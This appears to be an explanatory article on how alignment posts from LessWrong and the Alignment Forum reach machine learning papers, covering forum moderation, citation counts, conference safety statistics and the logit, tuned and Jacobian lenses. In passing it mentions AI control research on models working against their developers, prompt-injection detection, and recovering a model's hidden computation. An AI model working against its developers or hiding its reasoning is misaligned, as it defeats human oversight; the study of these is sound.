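# How alignment research published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum reaches the machine learning literature

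## How does publishing on a forum differ from publishing at a machine learning conference?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, do what people intend. Alignment researchers publish in the literature of machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data, and on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Forum posts are public and open to comments and votes, but they don't go through formal peer review, in which other researchers' assessments decide whether a venue publishes the work. Some posts influence academic research, some later become papers, and many do neither.

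### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, and AI was among its subjects from early on. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement, activity on LessWrong had shrunk to a fraction of its peak by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched the site on new code in late 2017. That team, which took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, also built the Alignment Forum, which replaced a smaller site called the Agent Foundations Forum. The Alignment Forum launched in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October 2018, according to the same wiki.

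*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018), by LessWrong's lead developer, described the site as a hub for technical alignment research and discussion, with a core goal of making it easier for newcomers to start. The site's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, explains why the team built a forum instead of founding a journal or conference. The team wrote that journals and conferences might once have been the best means, but a forum offers immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking. They also called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers did not yet share methods or standards for judging a paper, and they intended the forum to help develop some.

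There was also a more practical reason. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in a December 2025 fundraising appeal that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from public materials, if it was possible at all. People learned its ideas mostly by talking to a few people, chiefly Paul Christiano and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. So the forum began as a way for perhaps a hundred people to hold their conversations in public. That is probably why many posts assume readers know a lot of material that a machine learning researcher has never read.

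Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but moderators read a newcomer's first post before it goes live. Rejected posts stay visible in a separate area, which *Rejected Content Section* presents as a safeguard against moderators' mistakes. Language models have given moderators much more to review. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that new content more than tripled in 2025, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing. The 2026 policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or heavily edited in marked blocks. Software rejects posts that score too high on a detector of AI text, even those from established users.

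The Alignment Forum is more restrictive than LessWrong. As of 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review. Everyone else could post on LessWrong, and a member or an administrator might then promote the piece to the Alignment Forum. From August 2021, non-members could also submit a piece to the Alignment Forum and wait a few days for a decision. Everything that appears on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

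That arrangement has annoyed at least one academic, who had co-written a review of interpretability research. In the thread *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the academic described applying for membership three times without an answer and being unable to reply to comments on the review there. An administrator apologised, said a bug had caused the missing replies, and explained that a member is closer to a curator than to an author, since members decide what gets promoted. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum. The academic answered that a conference is open in a way the forum was not, because anyone can submit a paper and, if it gets in, join the discussion, and said that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Alignment Forum. This is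 one person's experience of promotion to the Alignment Forum, and the same text could have been posted on LessWrong straight away.

Readers vote on posts, and the front page ranks them by a combination of the resulting score, called karma, and recency. According to a guide by the site developer jimrandomh, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote counts for 1 to 16 points depending on the voter's karma, with the maximum requiring 500,000. A strong vote from someone with 25,000 karma is worth 10 points, so a score of 100 can come from ordinary votes by a hundred newcomers or strong votes by about ten such users. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to send to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

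Readers comment in threads under the post and vote on the comments as well. The author can reply immediately and correct the text. Nobody is assigned to read a post or required to judge it.

### One result, two routes

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model registers whether a statement is true even when the answer it gives is false. The model is a neural network, which computes in stages called layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the layer before. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, often several thousand for each word or piece of a word. A person cannot interpret these numbers by looking at them, so the researcher collects the activations for a few thousand statements, each labelled true or false, and trains a probe, a small model that predicts the label from the activations alone. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum,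 *w · a + b*, where *a* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A positive result counts as "true". If the probe also does well on statements that were not in its training data, the layer holds the information in a form that is easy to extract. A probe alone cannot show whether the network uses that information. Mechanistic interpretability research investigates such questions by examining a network's internal parts to find out how it computes its outputs.

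Suppose the probe works in early March. On the academic route, the researcher spends weeks or months writing a paper that surveys earlier work and compares the probe with existing methods. The researcher usually releases it first as a preprint (a paper made public before or without peer review) on arXiv, a repository whose moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. The researcher might also send a short version to a workshop, a small meeting attached to a conference. Workshops review lightly and usually do not count as formal publication, so the researcher can still submit the same work elsewhere.

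Outside the forums, alignment researchers generally publish at one of three annual machine learning conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In machine learning, unlike most sciences, a conference paper is a full publication and often carries more prestige than a journal article. In recent years, NeurIPS has taken submissions in May, announced decisions in September and met in December. Several reviewers, who are not told who wrote the paper, score it and raise objections. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision. The three conferences accept roughly a quarter to a third of submissions. If NeurIPS rejects a paper on a result found in March, the author can try ICLR, which decides in January and meets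 in the spring, more than a year after the finding. Journals have no yearly deadline and allow longer papers, but their rounds of review and revision can easily take as long.

An established LessWrong user can publish a post the same day they finish it, without anyone's permission, and the first comments may arrive within hours. The site does not require a survey of earlier work, a comparison with other methods or a list of references, although many authors include them. A conference has to find reviewers for every paper it considers, whereas a forum post is read only by people who happen to take an interest in it.

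Forum posts are also stored less safely than papers. arXiv keeps earlier versions of a paper when the author revises it, and conferences keep proceedings, but a forum post depends on the organisation that runs the site. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, warned in its December 2025 appeal that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million, though it promised that LessWrong's content would "somehow" end up in a fine place. The donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* has since shown $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. If Lightcone had closed, the posts might well have survived on another host. But an academic who cites a post is relying on a small charity's yearly budget, which is not true of someone who cites a NeurIPS paper.

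Indexing may matter more than these other differences, because researchers find most earlier work by searching for it, mainly on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature that also counts citations. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* requires a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles. LessWrong fits this condition badly because it takes posts on practically any subject. Under the same guidelines, pages should carry machine-readable tags for title, author and date, and pages that the search robots cannot reach may drop out of the index.

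The tags that get a site into Google Scholar's index are a smaller obstacle. In January 2023, *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* pointed out that the sites had no easy way to cite a post in a paper. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought a ready-made reference would be only mildly useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. The essayist Gwern Branwen then listed the few tags that had got a personal website indexed, which suggests that a determined site owner can manage it. *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* later noted that the citation tool was still missing and blamed its absence for part of the neglect of forum research in policy reports, but offered no data for that claim. One reply raised the complication that many authors post under usernames.

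According to the EA Forum thread *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, about 48 posts had been indexed. One commenter, who writes academic articles, guessed that they were indexed because papers had cited them. If that is right, a post appears in Google Scholar only after academics have found it some other way. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* explains that the index groups the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work to improve its ranking. A post that isn't indexed can't be grouped with the paper that grows out of it, so citations of the post don't improve the paper's ranking.

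Even when academics cite posts, they format the references oddly. The bibliography of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists "Alignment Forum" as the author of a 2022 post, so whoever wrote it gets no credit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists the forum as the venue, as it would a journal, and adds the web address.

These gaps carry over into surveys of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and acknowledges this as a limitation. It also leaves out arXiv preprints, so turning a post into a preprint would not get it into a review like this one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) drew on OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work that covers most arXiv papers, but had to collect OpenAI's and Anthropic's research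 from the companies' own sites because OpenAlex omits papers published there. It counted only papers with an author at one of a chosen set of universities and companies, so a preprint by an independent researcher working alone would not be included.

### Who the authors are

In 2021, the Alignment Forum's members were mostly people at established organisations, such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and their collaborators, so forum research is not just the work of outsiders. The forum's FAQ directs people without such connections to start on LessWrong.

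An independent researcher does research outside a university, a company or an established institute. Some are hobbyists, who work unpaid in their spare time. Others hold a personal grant, often from a charitable fund, to work on a problem for some months. Fellows are harder to classify because they have more help than the word "independent" suggests. A training programme gives them a stipend and usually a mentor, who may well work at a university or an AI company. Staff of nonprofit research groups and AI companies are not independent, nor are academics, including doctoral students. People move between these positions quickly, sometimes between publishing the post and the paper, so an author counts as independent or not based on their position when the post was published.

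### Four grades of uptake

Uptake means academic papers use a post's result, method or idea, whether or not they cite the post. It has four grades, and the invented probe can illustrate them all.

The post is *cited* when a paper lists it among its references. A citation may indicate a lot of influence or very little, since many are brief mentions in an introduction. Its *method is used* when another team trains the same kind of probe in its own experiments or builds directly on the procedure. The post is *converted* when its authors, alone or with new colleagues, rewrite it as a preprint, workshop paper, conference paper or journal article. Later researchers will then mostly cite the paper, so a count of references to the post will understate its influence.

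The remaining grade, *absorbed without citation*, is the hardest to establish. It applies when academic work takes an idea from a post without citing it. Similarity is not enough to prove this, because a second group may have reached the same result on its own, which is called independent rediscovery. If a university team published the same truth probe in June, three months after the post, it might have read the post in March or had the experiment running since January. Telling which requires more specific evidence, such as an acknowledgement, an unusual term that both texts share, or a dated exchange between the authors.

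## How much forum research reaches the academic record?

Nobody appears to have measured what fraction of forum posts academics later cite or use, or what fraction become papers. Researchers have counted the posts and papers and looked at who writes the papers. Those counts give a rough idea of scale, though each depends heavily on what the researchers chose to include.

### Posts and preprints up to 2022

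The largest attempt to compare the forum with the academic literature is now four years old. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, books, wikis and interview transcripts. They downloaded everything on the forum as of 21 March 2022 except event announcements. To select the arXiv papers, they started from a 2020 bibliography and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter that summarised alignment work, and their own reading.

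Kirchner and colleagues did not trace which posts turned into which papers, and a post may be a page of speculation or a finished experiment, so these totals can't be read as three posts for every paper. They also treated some 28,000 LessWrong posts as a comparison group and not as alignment research. The 2,138 posts therefore exclude alignment posts on LessWrong that no member had promoted to the Alignment Forum, and independent researchers probably wrote a good share of those.

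Output on the two platforms grew from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 a year by 2022. Part of that rise probably came from the Alignment Forum opening in 2018. Most authors had written fewer than five items, while six had written more than 60.

The apparent sharp fall in alignment papers on arXiv after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing, was an artefact of how Kirchner and colleagues had collected the papers. They had extended the 2020 bibliography by hand and suspected that they had missed newer work. To check, they trained a classifier to distinguish their alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that, given one paper of each kind, it ranks the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. With these included,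 the number of arXiv papers rose as fast as the number of forum posts.

The correction from 707 to 5,328 arXiv papers also turns the forum's three-to-one lead into a lead of about two and a half to one for arXiv. A classifier with an AUC of 0.75 makes many mistakes, so many of the added papers are presumably ordinary AI research, and the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Which venue held more alignment research in 2022 depends on how broadly one defines the field.

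The finding that theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv seems more reliable. Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to convert the title and abstract of each item into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. For the many posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs. An algorithm then sorted the items into five clusters, which the team named after looking at the most prolific authors in each. Three clusters came mostly from the forum: "alignment foundations", which tries to define notions such as agent and goal precisely; work on human values; and AI governance. The other two, on training agents that act in an environment and on making tools such as language models safe, came mostly from arXiv.

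Some of that separation could reflect style, since the model was given abstracts for papers and opening paragraphs for many posts. But the most prolific authors fit the cluster labels. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, both professors of robot learning at Berkeley, wrote the most items in the cluster on agents. Stuart Armstrong, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for most of that period, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote the most in alignment foundations. That cluster has 988 items, and its five most prolific authors had 444 credits between them. Even allowing for posts they wrote together, a handful of people, several of them institute staff, produced a large part of the forum's theory.

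A small survey by the same group supports the same conclusion. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports that about half of its 22 respondents in 2022 communicated their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. The sample is very small and probably favoured forum readers, because the group had announced the survey in a post of its own. One respondent described turning notes into a forum post as a way to work out the details and get feedback. Another spent 45% of the working week writing and editing posts, and said that much of this was "figuring things out as I go". For people who work like this, writing a post is part of the research, and many of their posts were never going to become papers, so a low rate of conversion would not be a failure.

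### Safety papers at the main conferences

More recent figures cover only papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) classifies all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

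| Conference year | Share on safety | Number on safety, out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The boundary of "AI safety" is unclear here too. A paper on false statements by language models could go into the first class or the second. The team published its instructions to the model so that others can check such choices. A modest shift in the boundary would change the totals, but it could hardly account for a rise from 9 papers to 999.

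Interpretability has the most papers, 657, followed by alignment training with 457. Agent foundations, the nearest match to the largest cluster in the 2022 collection, has 27 of the 2,328 papers. AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, has nine, although it is popular on the forums. Each paper got only one label, so some control papers may be under "monitoring" or another related category, and the 2022 clusters don't match these categories exactly. Even so, agent foundations makes up a far smaller share of these papers than of the forum's research. Theory that reaches academics must mostly do so outside these three conferences.

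The team also searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one of them. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, the most of any. Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42.

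These rankings depend on the counting rules. A fellowship programme could count as the lead organisation just for being thanked in the acknowledgments, while a company counted only if its own staff led the paper. The team also says that treating non-corporate organisations leniently raised Mila's total. When any affiliation counts, the companies rank ahead, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

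MATS fellows often post on the forums, so the MATS figure is relevant to forum research. Many people whom readers consider outsiders therefore get papers into conferences through a programme like MATS, and less often alone.

The funding figures support a similar conclusion. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many of the personal grants that independent researchers live on, appears in 10. Ten papers is very few for eight years of conferences, even if the search missed some. The team searched only the first page and the opening part of the acknowledgments, and estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Some grant holders had probably joined an organisation by the time their papers came out.

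Over the same period, the share of safety papers linked to any of these organisations fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve). Nine papers are too few to support a trend, but the 2026 share is also lower than the share for all earlier years combined. Subtracting the 2026 papers from the totals leaves roughly 450 linked papers out of 1,350 for 2019 to 2025, or about a third. The organisations are publishing more each year, but everyone else's output is growing faster. Newer groups missing from the team's list might explain a little of the drop, though probably not most of it.

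So most of the growth in conference work on safety comes from people with no visible tie to the organisations whose staff and fellows write much of what appears on the forums. The classification doesn't show whether these people read forum posts, because the team did not examine reference lists. The team lists forum posts and citation networks as possible subjects for later work.

### Why citation counts mislead

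Counting citations to posts would be a more direct measure, and other institutions have done this for their own blogs. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2017) used Scopus, a commercial citation database, to find out which of its blogs academics cited. The LSE Impact Blog alone had more than 200 citations. LSE also interviewed some of the academics who had cited its blogs several times to learn why.

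No comparable study of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum seems to exist. In *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, a user asked for a ranking, and the reply pointed to a one-off analysis from late 2023. That analysis counts only links from other LessWrong posts, so it leaves out citations in academic papers.

Even a careful count would be too low, by an unknown amount. Google Scholar indexes forum posts patchily, as the previous section described, and can list the ones it finds incorrectly. When a page lacks the right tags, the software guesses the title from the page's code, which a commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* suggested was why some posts appeared under the wrong title. Even with proper tags, some entries need fixing by hand. In *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, Gwern Branwen described periodically merging entries because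 Google Scholar had treated versions of one text as different works, and few forum writers are likely to do the same.

Citations are also undercounted because the same post can have several web addresses. Every Alignment Forum post has a different address on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the same posts. Kirchner and colleagues collected their forum posts from GreaterWrong. Three papers that cite one post might therefore give three different addresses, and a database could record them as citations of three different works.

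When a post becomes a paper, new citations go to the paper, so the post's citation count hides even more of its influence. Ranking posts by citations would therefore favour those that never became papers. Adding the paper's citations to the post's would overstate the post's influence, because the paper often contains experiments that the post did not.

Large databases built by following citations also tend to miss forum research. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes one, made by a former quantitative trader who was new to the field. The trader started with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out and summarise the ones about safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers, but its maker warns that it underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version. When a commenter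 asked about LessWrong, the maker replied that the first search had found a couple of posts and that there was no obvious systematic way to find the rest, but later began working on one. The method also missed two interpretability papers that Anthropic researchers had published on their own website, apparently because the arXiv versions had almost no citations.

### Forum posts in one reference list

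The reference list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate these problems. The paper reviewed what interpretability researchers had yet to solve. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, coordinated it. Nine of the 29 authors worked at universities, and most of the others were at AI companies or safety groups.

The part of the list that runs from Balesni to Reddy, which covers most of the alphabet, has about 315 entries. Of these, 26 are posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or roughly one in twelve. One post appears twice, so there are 25 distinct posts. (The list repeats several ordinary papers as well, so this is not a special hazard of posts.)

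Of the 25 posts, 18 have at least one author who also co-wrote the review. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is an author of eight. The seven posts that share no author with the review include a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous hobbyist, and one from 2022 by Paul Christiano, who was then running a small research nonprofit. The one-in-twelve figure therefore mostly reflects forum writers citing forum posts. These citations still count as uptake in the sense used here, since the posts have entered a research review, but they are little evidence that the posts reach anyone new.

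The entries are also hard for software to recognise. Eighteen of the posts have Alignment Forum addresses and seven have LessWrong addresses. One entry lists the Alignment Forum as the venue but links to LessWrong. Others list no venue and have "ai alignment forum" at the end of the title. A program that searched only for one site's name or address would miss many of the 25.

Some research posted on the forums also appears in papers. In 2022 Nanda, then an independent researcher, and a co-author posted an analysis of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule behind them. The review cites the ICLR paper that followed, so this work does not add to its count of posts. For another project, on the attention layers of language models, the review lists both a post from June 2024 and a preprint from the same month by an overlapping team, so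 the same line of research counts once as a post and once as a paper.

Doing the same count for a review written by academics outside this circle would help show whether they use forum posts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) would be a reasonable choice, since four of its five authors worked at American universities and the fifth at Salesforce, a software company. If it cited far fewer posts, academics might be overlooking the forums, but there are other possible explanations. The review first came out in July 2024, and at least six of the 25 posts in the first count date from August 2024 or later. It is also a guide for newcomers, organised by research task, and settled results are more useful in a guide than in a review of open problems. Rai and colleagues would also have had fewer posts of their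 own to cite.

A long list of posts would be just as hard to interpret, because it might mean that the academics had built on forum research or only that they had been thorough.

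## Which posts did academics use without waiting for a paper?

Of the 25 forum posts that Sharkey and colleagues cite, academics have probably made the most use of a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous hobbyist. It describes a method called the logit lens, which researchers took directly from the post and were still using in late 2026. A commenter on the post guessed that academics had cited it more than any other LessWrong post, though nobody had figures to check this. Academics also picked up two research fellows' discovery, posted in 2023, that certain strings make language models behave very strangely. Other people wrote the papers that followed both posts.

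### The logit lens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each position in a text, the largest GPT-2 holds a list of 1,600 numbers, and each of its 48 layers adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model normalises the list, which puts the numbers on a standard scale, and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per token. This produces a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

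In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied these final steps to the lists from earlier layers. If *h* is the list after some middle layer, LN is the normalisation and *W* is the output matrix, the lens computes

logits = *W* · LN(*h*)

The calculation skips the remaining layers and shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that point. It needs no training, because it uses only parts the model already has.

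In a toy example, a model has a vocabulary of three words and lists of only four numbers, and its input is "The capital of France is". The list after a middle layer is (4, 0, 4, 0). Normalising subtracts the average, 2, and divides by the standard deviation, also 2, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1). To score a word, we multiply these numbers by the word's row in the output matrix and add up the products. The row for "Paris" is (1, 1, 0, −1), so its score is 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 1. By the last layer the list is (6, 6, 0, 0), which normalises to (1, 1, −1, −1).

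| Word | Row in the output matrix | Middle layer: score | Middle layer: probability | Last layer: score | Last layer: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 27% | 3 | 95% |
| London | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 72% | 0 | 5% |
| blue | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −2 | 1% | −2 | under 1% |

Halfway through, the lens shows a word of the right type but the wrong city. The later layers correct it.

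nostalgebraist found much the same pattern in GPT-2, using part of the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3. The earliest layers often produced nonsense. Somewhat later layers tended to produce words of the right type, and the predictions then moved gradually towards the final one. After the fragment "aut", for instance, an early prediction was "oreceptor" and a later one was "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". By the middle layers, the model's eventual choice was usually already near the top of the ranking.

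The post also reported that the input seemed to vanish almost immediately. nostalgebraist compared the layers using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and found that everything after the first layer looked far more like the output than the input. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence changes depending on which distribution it is measured from. nostalgebraist repeated the comparison starting from the input, found a much smaller jump, and added the new plots to the post.

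Another example showed a limit of the lens. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. The model must have carried the information through the earlier layers in some form that the lens did not show. nostalgebraist had warned that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

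According to the post, the lens works because each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so there is little reason for the numbers to change meaning between layers. But nostalgebraist noted that a model could mix up the coordinates at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, which would make the lens useless. Later versions of the lens are mostly attempts to deal with this problem.

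### Citing a pseudonym

One commenter asked whether these facts were already known and suggested that, if not, there was "a paper in here". nostalgebraist never wrote one, and academics cited the post itself, usually as "nostalgebraist (2020)".

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) applies the method beyond language, to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. On a simple task, the answer appeared in the lens, in the model's output format, only around layers 7 and 8, but a trained probe could already read it at layer 5. So a late appearance in the lens does not mean that the model computed the answer late. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) also uses the original lens, cites the post, and notes that the lens can be brittle on some models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the method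 at textbook length and credits it in a footnote, which a citation database would probably miss, with a link to "the following blog post" on LessWrong.

Kao, Wu and colleagues had used the idea before the post, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (January 2020). They applied the output layer of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to BERT's earlier layers, and found that the output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any of them. A commenter later found the paper, judged the technique essentially the same, and suggested that anyone citing the post should cite the paper too.

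The post may have spread partly because nostalgebraist gave the technique a short name, offered it as a general tool for looking inside a model, and attached a notebook of code that readers could run in a browser, followed in May 2021 by a second notebook that covered more models. The name in particular has lasted, and researchers have called later methods the tuned lens, the future lens, the backward lens and the Jacobian lens. Kao and colleagues, by contrast, presented a surprising fact about BERT and used it to improve the model by duplicating layers, and their abstract doesn't name the technique. But GPT-style models also became far more important than BERT in the years that followed, so a tool for them would have found more users whatever its name.

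### The tuned lens

The original lens works well on GPT-2 but not on every model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3, and that keeping the model's last layer in the calculation helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had read.

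Even where the lens gave sensible words, it favoured some tokens too much. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared the averages with those of the model's final layer. They differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers of a version of GPT-Neo, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model. Because the lens's error is so large, a change in its predictions from one layer to the next may come from the lens rather than the model.

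Their solution was to train a correction for each layer:

logits = *W* · LN(*A h* + *b*)

The matrix *A* converts the list from the coordinates of its own layer to those of the last layer, and *b* adds a constant. Training adjusts *A* and *b*, but not the model, until the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. A full set of corrections took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight graphics processors, and the team released trained corrections for common models. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), accuracy in the middle layers was about 5–8% with the original lens and 30–36% with a trained one.

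A trained lens might use information that the model does not. To check, the team found the directions in the activations that most affected the lens, erased each one, and measured how much the model's output changed. In one layer of a Pythia model, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered for the lens also mattered for the model.

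The team also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, pieces of text that tell a model to ignore its instructions. The lens detected them perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But an existing method did as well on those five and clearly better on two others, so this result was a weak reason to adopt the lens.

Belrose and colleagues credit nostalgebraist fully, citing work from both 2020 and 2021 and thanking nostalgebraist for discussions that led to the paper. But the team was already close to the forums. Most members worked with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, and two were affiliated with FAR AI, an alignment nonprofit. To explain why a biased lens is a problem, the team cites Yudkowsky on how a rational person's beliefs should change. The first major improvement to the lens therefore came from people who already read this kind of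 writing, although one author, Jacob Steinhardt, was a professor at Berkeley.

### Does the lens show what the model uses?

As with a probe, finding a word in a layer does not prove that the model uses it. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational rather than causal." The lens shows which tokens a layer's numbers resemble, but to find out whether those tokens matter, researchers have to change the numbers and check the output.

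The way researchers train the tuned lens causes another problem. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Claude models at Anthropic, where they worked. One question required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens had learned to predict the final answer from early hints, so it showed "red" too soon, from layer 38 onwards, and largely skipped "Mars". The original lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced only fragments such as "vah".

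Their alternative is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The team makes a tiny change to the list at one layer and calculates how this changes the list at the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at every later one. A Jacobian is the matrix that records all these effects. It differs from one text to another, so they average it over a thousand texts to get one matrix *J* per layer:

logits = *W* · LN(*J h*)

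A token now scores highly if the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this would be the original lens if *J* left the list unchanged.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains the advantage of looking beyond the next word. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" along with other facts. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later, so a method that considers later words is more likely to find it. The tuned lens learns what usually accompanies an activation, including conclusions the model has not reached yet. The J-lens uses a tiny change to the activation, which leaves the model little room to reach new conclusions, so it stays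 closer to what the activation already contains.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens recovered the steps best on all six, though on two it was only modestly better than the original logit lens. They also erased the direction each lens associated with an intermediate step. On the multi-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses. The 2020 post had no causal evidence of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as a refinement of the logit lens, which they still consider "a very useful tool" in the layers where it works.

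### Replications and later use

Anthropic had invited Nanda to review the work, and Nanda posted the review on LessWrong with a partial replication. With two MATS fellows, Nanda built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, from 25 texts. The results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. The result on multi-step questions was unclear, because swapping the final answer in the activations always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda thought the failures might be due to the team's mistakes or to the use of a weaker model, and still accepted the main claims.

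A self-described beginner reported on LessWrong that the J-lens failed more completely on GPT-2. The beginner measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model itself predicted next, using 60 prompts. The original lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 layers in the next size up. Building the J-lens from 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference.

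This result alone doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which they considered intended because they want it to show the steps before the answer. The beginner also tested it on GPT-2, the model for which nostalgebraist designed the original lens. It is harder to explain why the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, since it is supposed to take later words into account. But the beginner never tested whether it could recover intermediate steps, and the larger of the two models had only 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Anthropic had mainly studied large models and did not know whether small ones would behave the same way. At most, the report shows that the J-lens is a poor replacement for the original lens when predicting upcoming words in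 small models.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) still uses the original lens, to recover the hidden steps of a computation that a model performs while writing meaningless filler. The lens is unreliable in early layers, so the experiments use only the second half of the model, where a Jacobian lens produces the same readings. Researchers who need only the later layers may have little reason to build anything more complicated.

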